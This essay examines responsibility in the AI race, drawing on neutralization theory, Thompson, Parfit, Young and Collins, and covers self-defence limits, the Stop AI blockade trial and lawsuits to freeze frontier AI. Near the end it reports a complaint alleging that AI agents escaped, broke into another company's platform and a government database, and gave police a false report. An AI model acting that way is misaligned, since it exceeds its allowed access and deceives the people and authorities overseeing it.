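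According to the journalist Andrew Marantz, Musk has said that if somebody is going to build AI with general human abilities anyway, he might as well try to be first. This is half of the hired killer's argument, since Musk did not add that the others would do it worse. Marantz also describes someone who didn't neutralize at all, a senior employee at an AI start-up who thought there was a 50% chance that AI would end life as we know it. Asked how he could go on helping to build it, he said that in the meantime he got "a nice house and car."

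### What the research supports

These similarities do not show that talk about rivals causes anyone to race. Even for ordinary crime, researchers disagree about whether neutralizations come before or after the act.

Minor (1981), in *Techniques of Neutralization*, surveyed 478 students twice, asking which excuses they accepted for minor misbehaviour, such as fighting and smoking marijuana, and what they had done themselves. The results mostly supported neutralization theory. But excuses predicted later behaviour better among students who had already misbehaved in that way, though Minor had expected them to matter most to beginners.

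Two studies differ on whether attitudes lead to delinquency or follow from it. Topalli, Higgins and Copes (2014), in *Causal Model of Neutralization Acceptance and Delinquency*, used data on young people aged 12 to 16 from a gang-prevention programme and concluded that neutralizing led to delinquency. Rebellon, Manasse and colleagues (2014), in *Rationalizing Delinquency*, followed 626 young people in New Hampshire and found that behaviour affected attitudes much more than the reverse. The New Hampshire study looked at attitudes to delinquency in general, which may partly explain the difference.

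Maruna and Copes (2005), in *What Have We Learned From Five Decades of Neutralization Research?*, reported only mixed support for neutralization theory and asked how anyone can neutralize something they have not yet done. They think neutralizations help explain why people keep offending or stop, rather than why they start. *Neutralization* (2021), a handbook chapter, is more favorable to the theory but still leaves open whether people neutralize before or after they offend.

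Whether the excuse comes before or after the act matters less for AI developers than for a teenager who steals one car. A developer decides repeatedly whether to hurry, so an excuse it first used after one launch is available before the next. Altman made the appeal to rivals in his email to Musk several months before they launched OpenAI. But a sincere reason would also come before the act, so the timing can't show whether Altman was neutralizing.

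Most research on the excuses of people in responsible jobs has studied prisoners. Klenowski and Copes (2013), in *Looking Back at Other People's Money*, interviewed 25 men convicted of crimes at work and found strong evidence that neutralizations, or excuses for wrongdoing, helped make the crimes possible. Klenowski (2012), in *Learning the Good With the Bad*, interviewed 40 white-collar prisoners and found some evidence that people learn these excuses from others, at work and elsewhere. If so, an excuse could spread through a company, or between companies as staff move. But prisoners have had years to think of justifications, and neither study compared them with colleagues who stayed honest and may have used the same excuses.

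Many criminologists believed that white-collar offenders were unusually good at neutralizing, or excusing their own wrongdoing. In *Revisiting the Guilty Mind*, Stadler and Benson (2012) compared them with other federal prisoners and found that the two groups might not think differently. Executives may therefore be no better than anyone else at excusing themselves, though their excuses may reach more people.

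*The role of self-interest in unethical pro-organizational behavior* (2024) is perhaps more relevant to AI companies, because it combines many studies of people who do wrong for their employer's benefit. On average, such behaviour correlated at 0.33 with measures of self-interest and 0.09 with measures of concern for others. This is a reason to be suspicious of people who say they acted only for the mission. But a correlation of 0.33 leaves about 90% of the variation unexplained, and none of the studies was about AI developers.

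### What the critics of race talk say

Long before Ó hÉigeartaigh called the US-China race largely a fiction, he and the philosopher Stephen Cave argued in "An AI Race for Strategic Advantage" (2018) that talk of a race could be dangerous even if nobody was yet racing. An official who hears that a rival is racing has reason to hurry, cut corners on safety and distrust offers to cooperate. When he gives speeches about the race, he gives the rival the same reasons.

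If Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh are right, people who cite rivals to justify racing help create the competition they cite. But they argued for this effect in their 2018 paper without measuring it, and rhetoric is unlikely to be the only cause, since OpenAI and Google would compete for customers even if everyone stopped using the word "race".

Karpf grants that Amodei has a conscience and believes what he says, but thinks that Amodei's concern "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions." His evidence is that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's share listing. He adds that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which already does the testing and auditing it wants the government to require of everyone.

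Karpf also attacks the plan to embed outside evaluators in AI companies. Amodei compared these evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks, but Karpf replies that banks admit supervisors only because the government makes them. He predicts that evaluators who sit beside Anthropic's staff and earn a fifth as much will eventually apply for jobs there, and he expects them to be about as independent as Arthur Andersen was when it audited Enron. This is a good objection whatever Amodei's motives are. Karpf's broader claim, that Amodei trusts the industry to regulate itself, is hard to reconcile with Amodei's earlier proposal for a federal agency that could halt a dangerous release.

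Some critics complain that AI leaders could just stop. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, did so in July after Amodei and more than a thousand others asked Washington to help build the tools for a slowdown. "It is their company," he wrote. Kratsios said much the same from the White House two months later.

Sinofsky is right that Amodei could stop, but that doesn't show Amodei is insincere. A fishing captain who campaigns for quotas because the cod are running out can keep fishing in the meantime without being a hypocrite, because if he alone stays in port, the other boats will catch the fish. But he would look less sincere if he bought a much bigger boat during the campaign.

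The Global Times article lists Anthropic's recent deals for computing power, including $35 billion with Lambda, $45 billion with Nscale and more than $100 billion with Amazon over ten years. Anthropic also needs computing power to serve its customers, so these deals don't prove that it wants to race. But they will make slowing down harder. Anthropic pays SpaceX about $1.25 billion a month, for example, and needs revenue to cover that.

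Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, says in the article that American executives are trying to turn a short-term lead into lasting barriers, "completing the shift from racers to rule-setters." Another Chinese researcher, Liu Dian, says compulsory audits would slow the leaders less than their competitors. Both points are plausible, but Global Times has a stake in them too. It boasts in the same article that Chinese models account for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face, and does not consider whether China might want to dominate the market.

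Alex Bores, a New York legislator, makes the most damaging charge, because it concerns what companies do when lawmakers propose rules. He wrote in September that technology companies have long said one thing in public and paid lobbyists "to do the very opposite" (quoted by Axios). His example was OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat bills in Massachusetts and other states that would require outside audits.

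### Telling a reason from a pretext

An argument can be self-serving and still be sound. A dentist earns money from every filling she recommends, but the patient may still have a cavity, and an X-ray is better evidence of that than her financial interest.

Calling the appeal to rivals a neutralization also assumes that the appeal fails as a defence, which critics still need to prove. Sykes and Matza define a neutralization as a defence that the speaker accepts but the law and society do not. If racing were the lesser evil, the appeal to rivals would be a good defence, so critics have to test the argument before they label it.

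Motives still matter, since duress excuses only people who acted because of the threat. Outsiders cannot check much of what a company says about its rivals, so they have to decide how far to trust it, and the company's actions are better evidence than its apparent sincerity.

A person who races only because a rival is close should slow down when the rival falls back, even if that means giving something up. Rotblat passed this test when he left Los Alamos. Anthropic and OpenAI have partly passed it. Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model, and Altman said safety concerns would delay OpenAI's share listing, which is the sort of sacrifice that Karpf found missing in Amodei. But neither company said it was slowing down because China had fallen further behind. Bessent does worse, because he rules out a pause even though he describes China as well behind.

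Honest speakers should also accept the same argument from their rivals. Amodei partly does this by conceding that China could reason as America does if the two were level. Bessent seems less likely to accept his own argument from a Chinese minister. This test is also awkward for American companies when they apply it to each other. If Anthropic can justify staying at the frontier because others are less careful, OpenAI can say the same about Anthropic, and Pachocki's essay comes close to doing so. The commentators in Global Times fail the test as well, since they treat American companies' market share as a bid for dominance and Chinese companies' market share as a gift to the world.

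Someone with a real reason can usually say what would change their mind. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, and Pachocki says that OpenAI will hold back further scaling "as needed". Both statements are better than nothing, but neither specifies a result that would trigger a halt. Anthropic had a more definite commitment to stop training, but dropped it in February. Bessent has given no condition. Some critics are no clearer about what would change their minds. They call a company greedy if it opposes regulation and accuse it of trying to shut out competitors if it asks for regulation, so no company could show them that it was sincere.

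The last sign is support for rules that would bind the speaker along with everyone else. A developer that races only because of its rivals should welcome such rules, since they would remove that pressure. Here the evidence favours Amodei. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the slow-talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*, and he has since proposed that the government be able to block Anthropic's own training. He has also called the trillions of dollars at stake a "trap", in an essay that Quartz described as partly "a positioning statement". Someone hiding a financial motive would be unlikely to draw attention to it this way, although admitting the motive does not weaken it.

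OpenAI's record is more mixed. It officially endorsed the July letter and agreed under the voluntary White House accord to bring in an independent auditor. But if Bores is right, OpenAI fought the state bills that would have required audits of its competitors as well. It may have had good objections to those bills, or wanted one national rule instead of fifty state rules. It could show this by backing a federal audit law at least as strict as the Massachusetts bill.

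## Who answers for harm that a race produces

Even a company with good motives may blame the race, rather than any single developer, for whatever goes wrong. If five companies each hurry because the other four do, it is hard to say which of them made AI dangerous. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) describe responsibility for such risks as "diffuse across many actors and systems" and think the usual ways of holding people to account are inadequate for them.

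### What makes a risk structural

Researchers used to divide the risks of AI into misuse, where somebody uses it to do harm, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, pointed out that both categories focus on the last step before the harm. They proposed also studying how a technology changes the incentives of the people around it, and how those incentives affect the technology in turn, which they called a structural perspective. They argued that in many situations the risk would stay about the same if one person or company behaved differently, so it may be more useful to ask what created the dangerous conditions than what triggered the harm.

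One example is the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. The car's vision system, which commentators first blamed, had detected her early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project.

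The pressure on the engineers helps explain the crash, but somebody still chose to turn off the brake. The word "structural" can obscure that choice. In a comment on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah wrote that the word suggests to him that "there was no specific person or organization that was in the wrong." Zwetsloot and Dafoe were asking which policies would reduce the risk, and they do not claim that nobody was at fault. Changing the incentives may be the best policy even when many people are at fault.

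### The problem of many hands

Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called a similar difficulty the "problem of many hands". So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. He rejected the usual solutions of blaming whoever is in charge or blaming everyone collectively. He preferred to ask whether each person helped cause the outcome and whether ignorance or compulsion excuses them.

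Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, replies to the replaceability argument, which excuses a person because someone else would have done the same in her place. He argues that if this excuses her, it also excuses everyone who might have replaced her, and then nobody is responsible. He therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome had nobody else done enough to bring it about.

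He also recommends describing the outcome more precisely. It may be impossible to say who caused the environmental harm from an oil spill, but possible to find out who skipped the usual precautions when drilling the well. Similarly, a particular person decided to test a certain model for two weeks instead of six, even though no single person caused the AI race.

Thompson wrote about organisations, which usually have someone with the authority to fix them, whereas rival companies have no common boss. He also admits that after we have blamed each person for what she did, the total blame may fall well short of the harm. People who blame the race are often pointing to this gap.

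### Five developers

Suppose five developers are building similar models. If they all take their time, the risk of catastrophe is 5%. Each one that hurries adds two percentage points, so the risk is 15% if all five hurry.

The structure of the race does not excuse everyone here. If any one developer slowed down alone, the risk would fall from 15% to 13%, which means 160 million fewer expected deaths, even though a 13% risk would remain. A developer might reply that its rivals would hurry even more if it slowed down, but that is the lesser-evil argument, and the developer has to defend it.

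In a harder version, the risk rises by the full ten points as soon as one developer hurries, and further haste adds nothing. If all five hurry, no single developer makes a difference, as with Parfit's two gunmen. Petersson (2004) explains in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* that Parfit relied mainly on such cases to show that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. The five developers together add ten points of risk, so on Parfit's view each is wrong to hurry.

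Parfit restricted the set to the smallest group of people who would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently. A sixth company that tested its models carefully would not belong to that group.

Parfit later changed his mind. In a rough draft, *What We Together Do* (1988), he wrote that "the mistake was mine" and that we never need to appeal to what we together do. We may not need to here either, because no developer can be sure that the others will hurry regardless of what it does. If its slowing down has a one in ten chance of leading all the others to slow down too, hurrying adds one percentage point to the expected risk, or 80 million expected deaths.

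It also does not follow that each developer bears the whole blame. When five people plan a murder together, a court may convict each of them of murder, but these developers have no common plan, and each would prefer the others to go slowly. In the first version, a developer blamed for all ten points would be answering for eight it could not have removed. Parfit's principle implies that each developer acts wrongly, but it does not establish how wrongly. Shrader-Frechette (1987), in *Parfit and Moral Mathematics*, accused him of assuming an easy way to get from the total effects of a set of acts to responsibility for each one.

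The New Statesman illustrates the difficulty with another of Parfit's cases, in which many torturers each turn a dial by too little for any victim to notice. Turning one victim's dial up a thousand steps, which causes agony, seems worse than turning a thousand victims' dials up one step each. Similarly, a developer that skips all its tests seems worse than one that ends them a day early, even if both belong to the same dangerous set.

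Dividing the blame equally gives each developer two points. That is the right answer in the first version, and equal division might be a fair way to split a bill for compensation. But if five more companies join the race and the total risk stays at 15%, each share falls from two points to one, although none of the original five has become more careful. A developer could therefore reduce its blame by encouraging more companies to race.

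Parfit (1984), in *Five mistakes in moral mathematics*, rejected this "share-of-the-total" view because it leads to bad decisions. In his example, four people are needed to rescue a hundred trapped miners. I could be one of the four, or I could save ten other people elsewhere while somebody else takes my place. If I credit myself with 25 of the hundred lives, I will join the miners' rescue, and the other ten people will die. A safety researcher might make the same mistake by taking a job at a famous laboratory that could easily hire someone else, instead of one at a government inspectorate that has nobody.

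A better approach is to judge each developer by the risk it added, what it knew, what else it could have done, and any fault it bore for starting the race. The developers' shares of the blame need not add up to 100%.

### Responsibility for changing the race

Deciding who is to blame for a race does not settle who should change it. In *Responsibility and Global Justice*, the political philosopher Iris Marion Young (2005) calls the usual way of assigning responsibility the liability model. It assigns responsibility for a past harm to whoever caused it voluntarily and knowingly. She adds a social connection model, in which everyone who contributes to an unjust process shares responsibility for changing it, whether or not they are to blame. This responsibility is mainly forward-looking, and people can meet it only by acting with others.

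Young's main example is the clothing industry. A shopper who buys a cheap shirt does not deserve blame for conditions in the factory that made it, but she takes part in the system that sustains them. The factory's owners say they cannot afford better ventilation because competitors would undercut them, which is very close to the appeal to rivals. Young accepts that the pressure on them is real, but still blames managers who put productivity above their workers' health. An AI developer that skips safety tests is more like the managers than the shopper. It is to blame for what it did, and it also has a responsibility to help change the race.

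Young died in 2006, leaving unfinished the book in which she developed these ideas. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Responsibility for Justice*, she thought that what we can ask of people depends on four things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Justice* explains them:

- Power: how much influence a person or organisation has over the process.
- Privilege: how easily they could bear the cost of changing what they do.
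- Interest: how much they stand to gain from a change, which gives even victims some responsibility.
- Collective ability: whether they belong to a group, such as a union, that can already organise people.

### Nussbaum's objection

Young held that people who neglect this responsibility deserve criticism but not blame. Martha Nussbaum objected in her foreword to the book that if someone ought to help change a process and does not, then once the time for acting has passed, she is guilty of having failed. Suppose a chief executive ought to propose a common testing standard to her competitors this year but does not. It would be strange if she stopped being responsible when the year ended.

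Young could reply that blame is counterproductive. She thought that people who feel accused become defensive and look for somebody else to accuse, and in a race they can always accuse a competitor. This is a good reason to be careful when speaking to the chief executive, but it does not show that the chief executive is blameless.

Another reply is that the responsibility is political. *Iris Marion Young's "Social Connection Model" of responsibility* (2016) contrasts political responsibility with moral and legal responsibility. Someone who never votes may be a poor citizen without being guilty of anything. The same might be true of someone who uses a chatbot and never thinks about how its developer tests it, but this is harder to say of someone who runs an AI company.

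The best reply to Nussbaum's objection is that nobody can work on every injustice they contribute to, so people have some choice about which to take on. An accountant who ignores the AI race because she spends her evenings campaigning for cheaper housing has not failed in her duty. But the objection still applies to people who never act against any injustice, and to those with so much power over one process that they can hardly claim to be needed elsewhere.

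### What each group should do

In a talk that the Carnegie Council reported, Young offered the four grounds as a way to decide "where to put one's energies".

Chief executives have the most direct power over the pace of the race, and most could lose a lot of money without hardship. They want to survive as much as anyone does, and they are few enough to meet in one room. They should jointly ask their governments for a minimum testing period that binds them all.

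A single researcher has little power over a launch, but she is hard to replace and could probably find another job. She has the most power when she acts with colleagues, as more than 1,200 AI employees did in their July statement. The staff who test models could agree in writing not to approve any model until its tests are finished.

Investors control money that developers need, and many could absorb a loss. They can also act together through stockholder groups, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives as an example of collective ability. A pension fund with shares in two developers gains little when one overtakes the other, and its members would suffer from a catastrophe along with everyone else. It should vote at both companies to require the board to see outside evaluators' findings before a launch.

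Chip makers have great power over the AI race because there are few of them. The AI researcher David Krueger told Canadian parliamentarians that chips were "a key point of intervention", since the race could not continue at anything like its current pace without them (openparliament.ca). The companies are rich and few enough to coordinate, but they profit from the race, so others may have to press them to act. Their sales contracts should let inspectors check how large buyers use the chips during any agreed slowdown.

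Governments can impose rules on every developer in their territory, pay for inspections and negotiate with each other. They also have an interest in keeping their citizens alive. Young saw no excuse for American governments that fail to enforce labour standards, but some excuse for poor countries that have to compete for investment. The United States and China likewise have less excuse than a country with no leading developer. They should set a legal minimum for testing and pay inspectors to enforce it, so that companies need not fear that testing carefully will put them behind competitors.

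A customer who cancels her subscription will not slow the race, and a blind user who relies on AI to read her post may find the service hard to give up. But customers are among the people the race endangers, and large customers have some power. Young notes that in 2003 Milwaukee's council voted unanimously to buy staff clothing only from manufacturers that met certain labour conditions. A hospital group could similarly refuse to buy models from developers that do not publish their safety tests, and ordinary users could ask their employers to do the same.

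Godoy (2013), in *Reconceiving Responsibility*, thinks Young's model starts to fail when people try to apply it, because it is unclear who decides what counts as an injustice. His example is the bans on child labour in the 1990s, which left many children without an income and drove some into sex work. An AI slowdown could also hurt people it was meant to protect, for example by delaying a malaria drug, which is a good reason to consult people in poor countries about the terms of a slowdown.

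### The duty to form a group that can act

Several of these duties depend on groups that do not exist yet. The philosopher Stephanie Collins argues, as Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Group Duties* discusses, that a group can have duties of its own only if it has a way of making decisions. The five developers have no way of making decisions together, so on her view they cannot have a group duty to slow down. And if nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do, no single developer has a duty to make all five slow down. It seems to follow that nobody has a duty to bring about a joint slowdown.

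Collins answers in *Collectives' Duties and Collectivisation Duties* that each member can have a duty to take steps towards forming a group that can act. Once the group exists, the group itself acquires the duty to act. In *Beyond Individualism*, Collins adds that people have duties to signal that they are willing to coordinate.

Each of the five developers could tell the others on what terms it would slow down. They could then agree on a panel to decide when those terms had been met, and give it the power to call a pause, as far as antitrust law allows. The panel could have a duty to call one, and people could blame it if it did not. Thompson similarly proposes giving named overseers the job of finding and fixing dangerous flaws in how an organisation works. He admits that this involves more people, but their responsibilities would be clearer.

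A developer that says "I cannot stop this alone" is probably right, and on Collins's account that is why it has a duty to look for others who could help stop it. We can then ask which competitors it has approached, what it offered them and how they replied.

Schwenkenbecher, in *The Epistemology of Group Duties*, doubts that groups fall as neatly into types as Collins suggests, and would start from what people know. She describes a trail ride on which a friend had a bad fall and the two other riders stopped. They hardly needed a decision procedure to see that they should help her together. AI developers lack the riders' friendship, but several of their leaders have said publicly that they would like everyone to slow down, so they know enough about each other's views to start talking.

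*Distributing Collective Obligation* argues that people are not excused from doing their part just because they believe others will not do theirs. This seems right even for a developer that reasonably expects its rivals to refuse, at least when asking is easy, since each developer may be waiting for another to ask first. If a developer makes a serious offer and the others turn it down, it is not to blame for the group's failure to form. But it still adds two points of risk whenever it hurries, and it needs a separate defence for adding them.

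## Whether the endangered public may forcibly stop developers

If a developer offers its competitors fair terms and they refuse, it may go on racing. What the people it endangers may then do about it depends partly on whether the racing is justified, because people must normally let a justified act go ahead but may resist one that is only excused.

If racing is the lesser evil, people who obstruct a careful developer are usually in the wrong, as the dock owner was in *Ploof v. Putnam* when his employee cast off a family's boat in a storm. But if the developer's leaders are only acting under great pressure, or are sincerely mistaken about China, the public keeps its claim to protection. Nobody has shown that racing is the lesser evil, so it matters how far that claim goes.

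### People who endanger others without full blame

Philosophers disagree about when people who endanger others lose their protection against force. In "Self-Defense" (1991), Judith Jarvis Thomson imagined a man who has been pushed off a cliff and will crush you when he lands. She thought you may kill him to save yourself because, even though he is not at fault, he would otherwise violate your right not to be killed. In "Killing the Innocent in Self-Defense" (1994), Michael Otsuka replied that the falling man is no more responsible for your danger than a bystander is. He argued that since you may not kill a bystander to save yourself, you may not kill the falling man either.

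Jeff McMahan's view lies between these two. He thinks people are liable to defensive force if they are morally responsible for an unjust threat, even if they are not to blame for it. In his best-known example, a careful driver loses control of a well-maintained car through bad luck and heads towards a pedestrian. McMahan holds that she is liable because she chose to drive, knowing that cars occasionally do this. In *Defensive Killing* (2014), Helen Frowe asks whether the person deliberately passed up a reasonable opportunity to avoid posing the threat.

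Unlike the falling man, an AI company's chief executive knows the danger and has months to think about it. The risk she takes is also far greater than a careful driver's. On Frowe's test, much depends on whether she has turned down reasonable ways to slow the race. If racing is unjustified, then on all of these views she has probably lost the right not to be stopped, though a cleaner in her building has not. Even Otsuka's view protects only people who are not responsible for the threat.

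But developers' right not to be stopped is much narrower than their right not to be attacked. McMahan counts necessity as part of liability, so on his account nobody is liable to more harm than it takes to avert the threat. If a court order can stop a developer, its leaders are liable to the order but not to violence.

Governments do not need to settle this debate before they act. A fire inspector may close a nightclub with blocked exits without first deciding whether the owner is to blame, because closing a business does much less harm than a fire. A legislature can likewise limit how fast companies develop AI even if everyone who works for them is blameless.

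### Why private violence fails

Most writers on self-defence accept some version of these four limits:

1. Necessity: no less harmful way of averting the danger is available.
2. Proportionality: the harm done is not excessive compared with the harm averted.
3. Prospect of success: the force has a real chance of averting the danger.
4. Priority of public authority: private people leave the matter to courts, police and lawmakers if these are able to deal with it.

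Violence against developers or their staff fails all four. It fails the third most plainly, because a company can replace anyone it loses, and several companies and states are building the same technology. An attack would probably make developers more secretive, drive away the outside evaluators who can check on them, and discredit everyone who campaigns for a slowdown.

Replaceability counts against using force on developers, even though it is a poor excuse for developers themselves. Only averting a threat could justify defensive force, and harming someone whom the company will replace does not avert it. A developer that hurries is still responsible for the risk it adds, even if others would hurry too.

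A person who fears extinction cannot justify killing someone by arguing that even a tiny chance of saving eight billion people outweighs one death. Nobody has evidence that an attack would lower the risk, just as a developer has none for its favourable guess about its rivals, and an attack could easily raise the risk. Anyone who believed in some enormous danger could also use the same argument to justify almost any crime.

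Violence fails the other two limits because there are lawful and less harmful remedies. The US government has already used export controls to suspend Anthropic's best models for several weeks. Congress could pass a law, and plaintiffs are asking courts to intervene. These remedies may be slow or fail, but their failure would not make violence more likely to work.

At a press conference before the trial of an anti-AI protester, David Krueger told protesters that AI companies "have put a gun to all of our heads", according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*. He was calling for non-violent action. The comparison would be a poor argument for violence, because disarming a gunman ends the danger he poses, while removing any one person would not end the AI race.

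The group he was addressing, Stop AI, had itself opposed violence. In November 2025 it announced that one of its founders had assaulted a member, and that it feared he might get a weapon and use it against AI companies' employees. KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial* reports that the founder has since left the group.

### The blockade of OpenAI's offices

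On Saturday, 22 February 2025, members of Stop AI chained and locked the front door of OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco and sat down in front of it. The offices were closed that day, according to KQED. One of the members, Guido Reichstadter, said beforehand, "We have the right of necessity to take nonviolent direct action." Wynd Kaufmyn, who had taught computer science at a local college for more than forty years, later said the group believed there was a credible risk of human extinction within one to three years.

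The police told the protesters that they were on private property and could continue if they moved a few feet to the public pavement. The protesters refused, and officers cited them and cut the chain. This account comes from *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors*, a press release from the San Francisco District Attorney's office, which prosecuted Kaufmyn.

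In June 2026 a jury found Kaufmyn guilty of interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to do so, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse, Local News Matters reported. Her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, said that Judge Michael Begert dismissed the business-interference charge on free-speech grounds. Kaufmyn was sentenced to 14 days in jail, of which she would serve seven, and ordered to stay at least 20 yards from the building (Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*). She began serving her sentence on 14 August and, according to IBTimes UK's *Regain Your Humanity* (2026), is believed to be the first person jailed for a protest against AI.

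It is unclear whether the judge let the jury consider necessity. When the trial began, Mishaan planned to argue it, but the judge had not yet agreed to allow it. The Israeli news site ynet later reported that the jury was not persuaded that Kaufmyn's fears justified breaking the law, which suggests that jurors heard the argument in some form. Gazetteer SF reported that Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher at Berkeley, testified for the defence.

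Russell's appearance is some evidence that the danger from AI was an issue at the trial, because judges can exclude expert evidence that has no bearing on the case. NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* reports that in April a federal judge had refused to let him discuss extinction scenarios in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. But jurors can hear about a defendant's fears without being told that those fears could be a defence, so the verdict does not show that the jury weighed the risk of extinction and found it too small.

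Necessity would have been hard to prove in any case. Defendants in California must show that they more likely than not acted in an emergency, had no adequate legal alternative, created no greater danger than the one they avoided, and had not substantially contributed to the emergency. They must also show that a reasonable person would have thought the act necessary. Kaufmyn had not helped to cause the danger, and her sit-in did little harm. But she could have protested lawfully on the pavement, which was no less likely to stop OpenAI from building superintelligence than locking its offices on a Saturday.

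The blockades may have worked better as publicity. Reichstadter said they had drawn attention around the world and led a member of the group's legal team to serve Altman with a subpoena to testify. A judge later quashed the subpoena. Publicity can be a good reason for a protest, but necessity requires the act itself to avert the harm.

### Why judges usually refuse the defence

In *United States v. Schoon* (1991), protesters against American aid to El Salvador had gone into a tax office in Tucson, Arizona, splashed fake blood and disrupted its work. The trial judge ruled out a necessity defence. The Ninth Circuit agreed and went further, holding that necessity can never excuse what it called indirect civil disobedience, which means breaking a law, or interfering with a policy, that is not itself the object of the protest.

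The judges gave three main reasons. A policy that Congress has lawfully adopted cannot in itself count as a harm that citizens may break the law to prevent. A protest at a tax office is unlikely to end the policy, because somebody else would have to decide to change it. And protesters always have a legal alternative, because they can try to persuade Congress.

The last reason is too strong, because a legal alternative can be so hopeless that nobody could reasonably rely on it, and the judges' own test requires the alternative to be reasonable. The second is better, and it also applies to Stop AI, since its blockade could end the race only by persuading lawmakers or companies to act. The first applies less well, because Congress has not passed a law ordering OpenAI to race. Stop AI's protest was also more direct than the one in Tucson, where the tax office had no say over US policy in El Salvador.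 *Schoon* is also a federal decision and does not bind the California courts that tried Kaufmyn.

*R v Jones* (2006) concerned people who had broken into or tried to damage military bases in England around the start of the Iraq war. They relied on an English statute that lets anyone use reasonable force to prevent a crime, and argued that the war was a crime of aggression. The House of Lords held that aggression was a crime in international law but not in English law, so the statute did not help them. AI protesters would have the same difficulty, since racing to build AI is not a crime in itself.

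Lord Hoffmann added that in a functioning state citizens must normally leave the use of force to the authorities, even when they expect a crime. But he thought civil disobedience had an honourable history in Britain. He said protesters should avoid excessive damage and accept the penalties, and that in return prosecutors and judges should show restraint and take conscientious motives into account.

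Kaufmyn largely kept her side of this bargain by admitting what she had done and saying she was willing to accept the consequences. Khan (2026), in *AI Safety Protester Jailed as Political Pressure and Public Backlash Over AI*, condemns her imprisonment and calls for the protection of peaceful protest. A week in jail is much less than the year she could have faced, but it still seems harsh for a sit-in outside a closed office.

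District Attorney Brooke Jenkins said the verdict rejected the idea that "protesters can endanger public safety as a means to an end." That principle is fair, but it would apply much more strongly to a company that knowingly accepts a chance of killing everyone.

### What climate protesters have been able to tell juries

Climate protesters have tried similar defences for years, usually without success. In October 2023 two students, Daniel Knorr and Noah Crane, sprayed orange paint on the Radcliffe Camera, a historic library in Oxford. According to their own campaign, Just Stop Oil (2026), the judge ruled out two defences before the trial. One was that a conviction would disproportionately limit their right to protest, and the other was that they believed the building's owners would have consented. Both men received suspended sentences in September 2026.

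Some English judges have gone further and forbidden defendants to tell the jury why they acted. Prospect's *Sending climate protesters to prison shows the law is an ass* reports that Judge Silas Reid often told environmental protesters not to cite climate change as their motive. He jailed one who disobeyed, a care worker named David Nixon, for two months. Reid thought defendants wanted the jury to look at the case "in a moral way rather than in a legal way."

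That is a reasonable concern if the law gives the jury no defence to apply. But if a defence depends on what the defendants reasonably believed, jurors can hardly decide it without hearing what the belief was. Jailing people for giving their reasons also makes the court look afraid of what the jury might think.

Juries that do hear defendants' reasons sometimes acquit. In 2008 an English jury cleared six Greenpeace activists who had damaged a chimney at the Kingsnorth coal power station. The activists relied on a statutory defence for people who damage property to protect other property, and the climate scientist James Hansen testified for them. In Washington State, a trial judge refused to let Ken Ward plead necessity after he interrupted the flow of an oil pipeline. An appeal court held in 2019 that the judge should have allowed the defence, partly because Ward's decades of lawful campaigning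 were evidence that the legal alternatives had failed.

Ward's case suggests that an AI protester who had spent years lobbying, voting and suing without effect would have a better claim to have run out of lawful options than one who started with a blockade. Stop AI's members would find this difficult to show in 2026, when politicians have only recently begun to take the danger seriously. They would at least avoid an obstacle that animal rights activists have met in court, where a judge ruled that necessity does not cover a risk of harm to animals (trial transcript, Nonhuman Rights Project, *Necessity Ruling from Vol. 10*, 2025).

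### Asking a court to freeze development

A lawsuit lets the public ask a court, which has the authority to use force, to stop developers. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits (Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI) asked the Superior Court in San Francisco for an order against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. They want to freeze the development of frontier AI, according to *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development* (Nagle, 2026). No ruling had appeared by early December.

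The case rests on California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* begins with harm that has already happened. It cites the OpenAI agents that escaped in July and broke into another company's platform, and AI models that got into an Australian government health database and gave a false report to the Philadelphia police. The groups also cite the companies' own warnings as evidence against them. Amodei has put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at about 25%, and Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

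The incidents may matter more than the forecasts, since Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reports that lawyers doubt whether anyone can sue to prevent an AI catastrophe before it happens. This California law also requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property because of the practice. The state's Supreme Court held in 2023 that an organisation can meet this requirement by spending its own resources to counter a practice that threatens its mission, so the nonprofits may be able to sue. But a judge might still think that halting an industry is too large a remedy for a few break-ins, or that the decision belongs to Congress.

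In September, Florida sought a narrower, temporary order to stop OpenAI from developing its AI further without "third-party approved safety guardrails", as Slashdot's *Florida Invokes Extinction Fears In Legal Bid To Halt OpenAI Development* (2026) reports. A state government has a better claim than a private group to act for the public, and an order with conditions gives the company a way to resume work. But Florida's order would bind only OpenAI, leaving its competitors free to continue. The nonprofits' order would cover five leading American companies, so none would lose ground to the other four, though it would not bind China.

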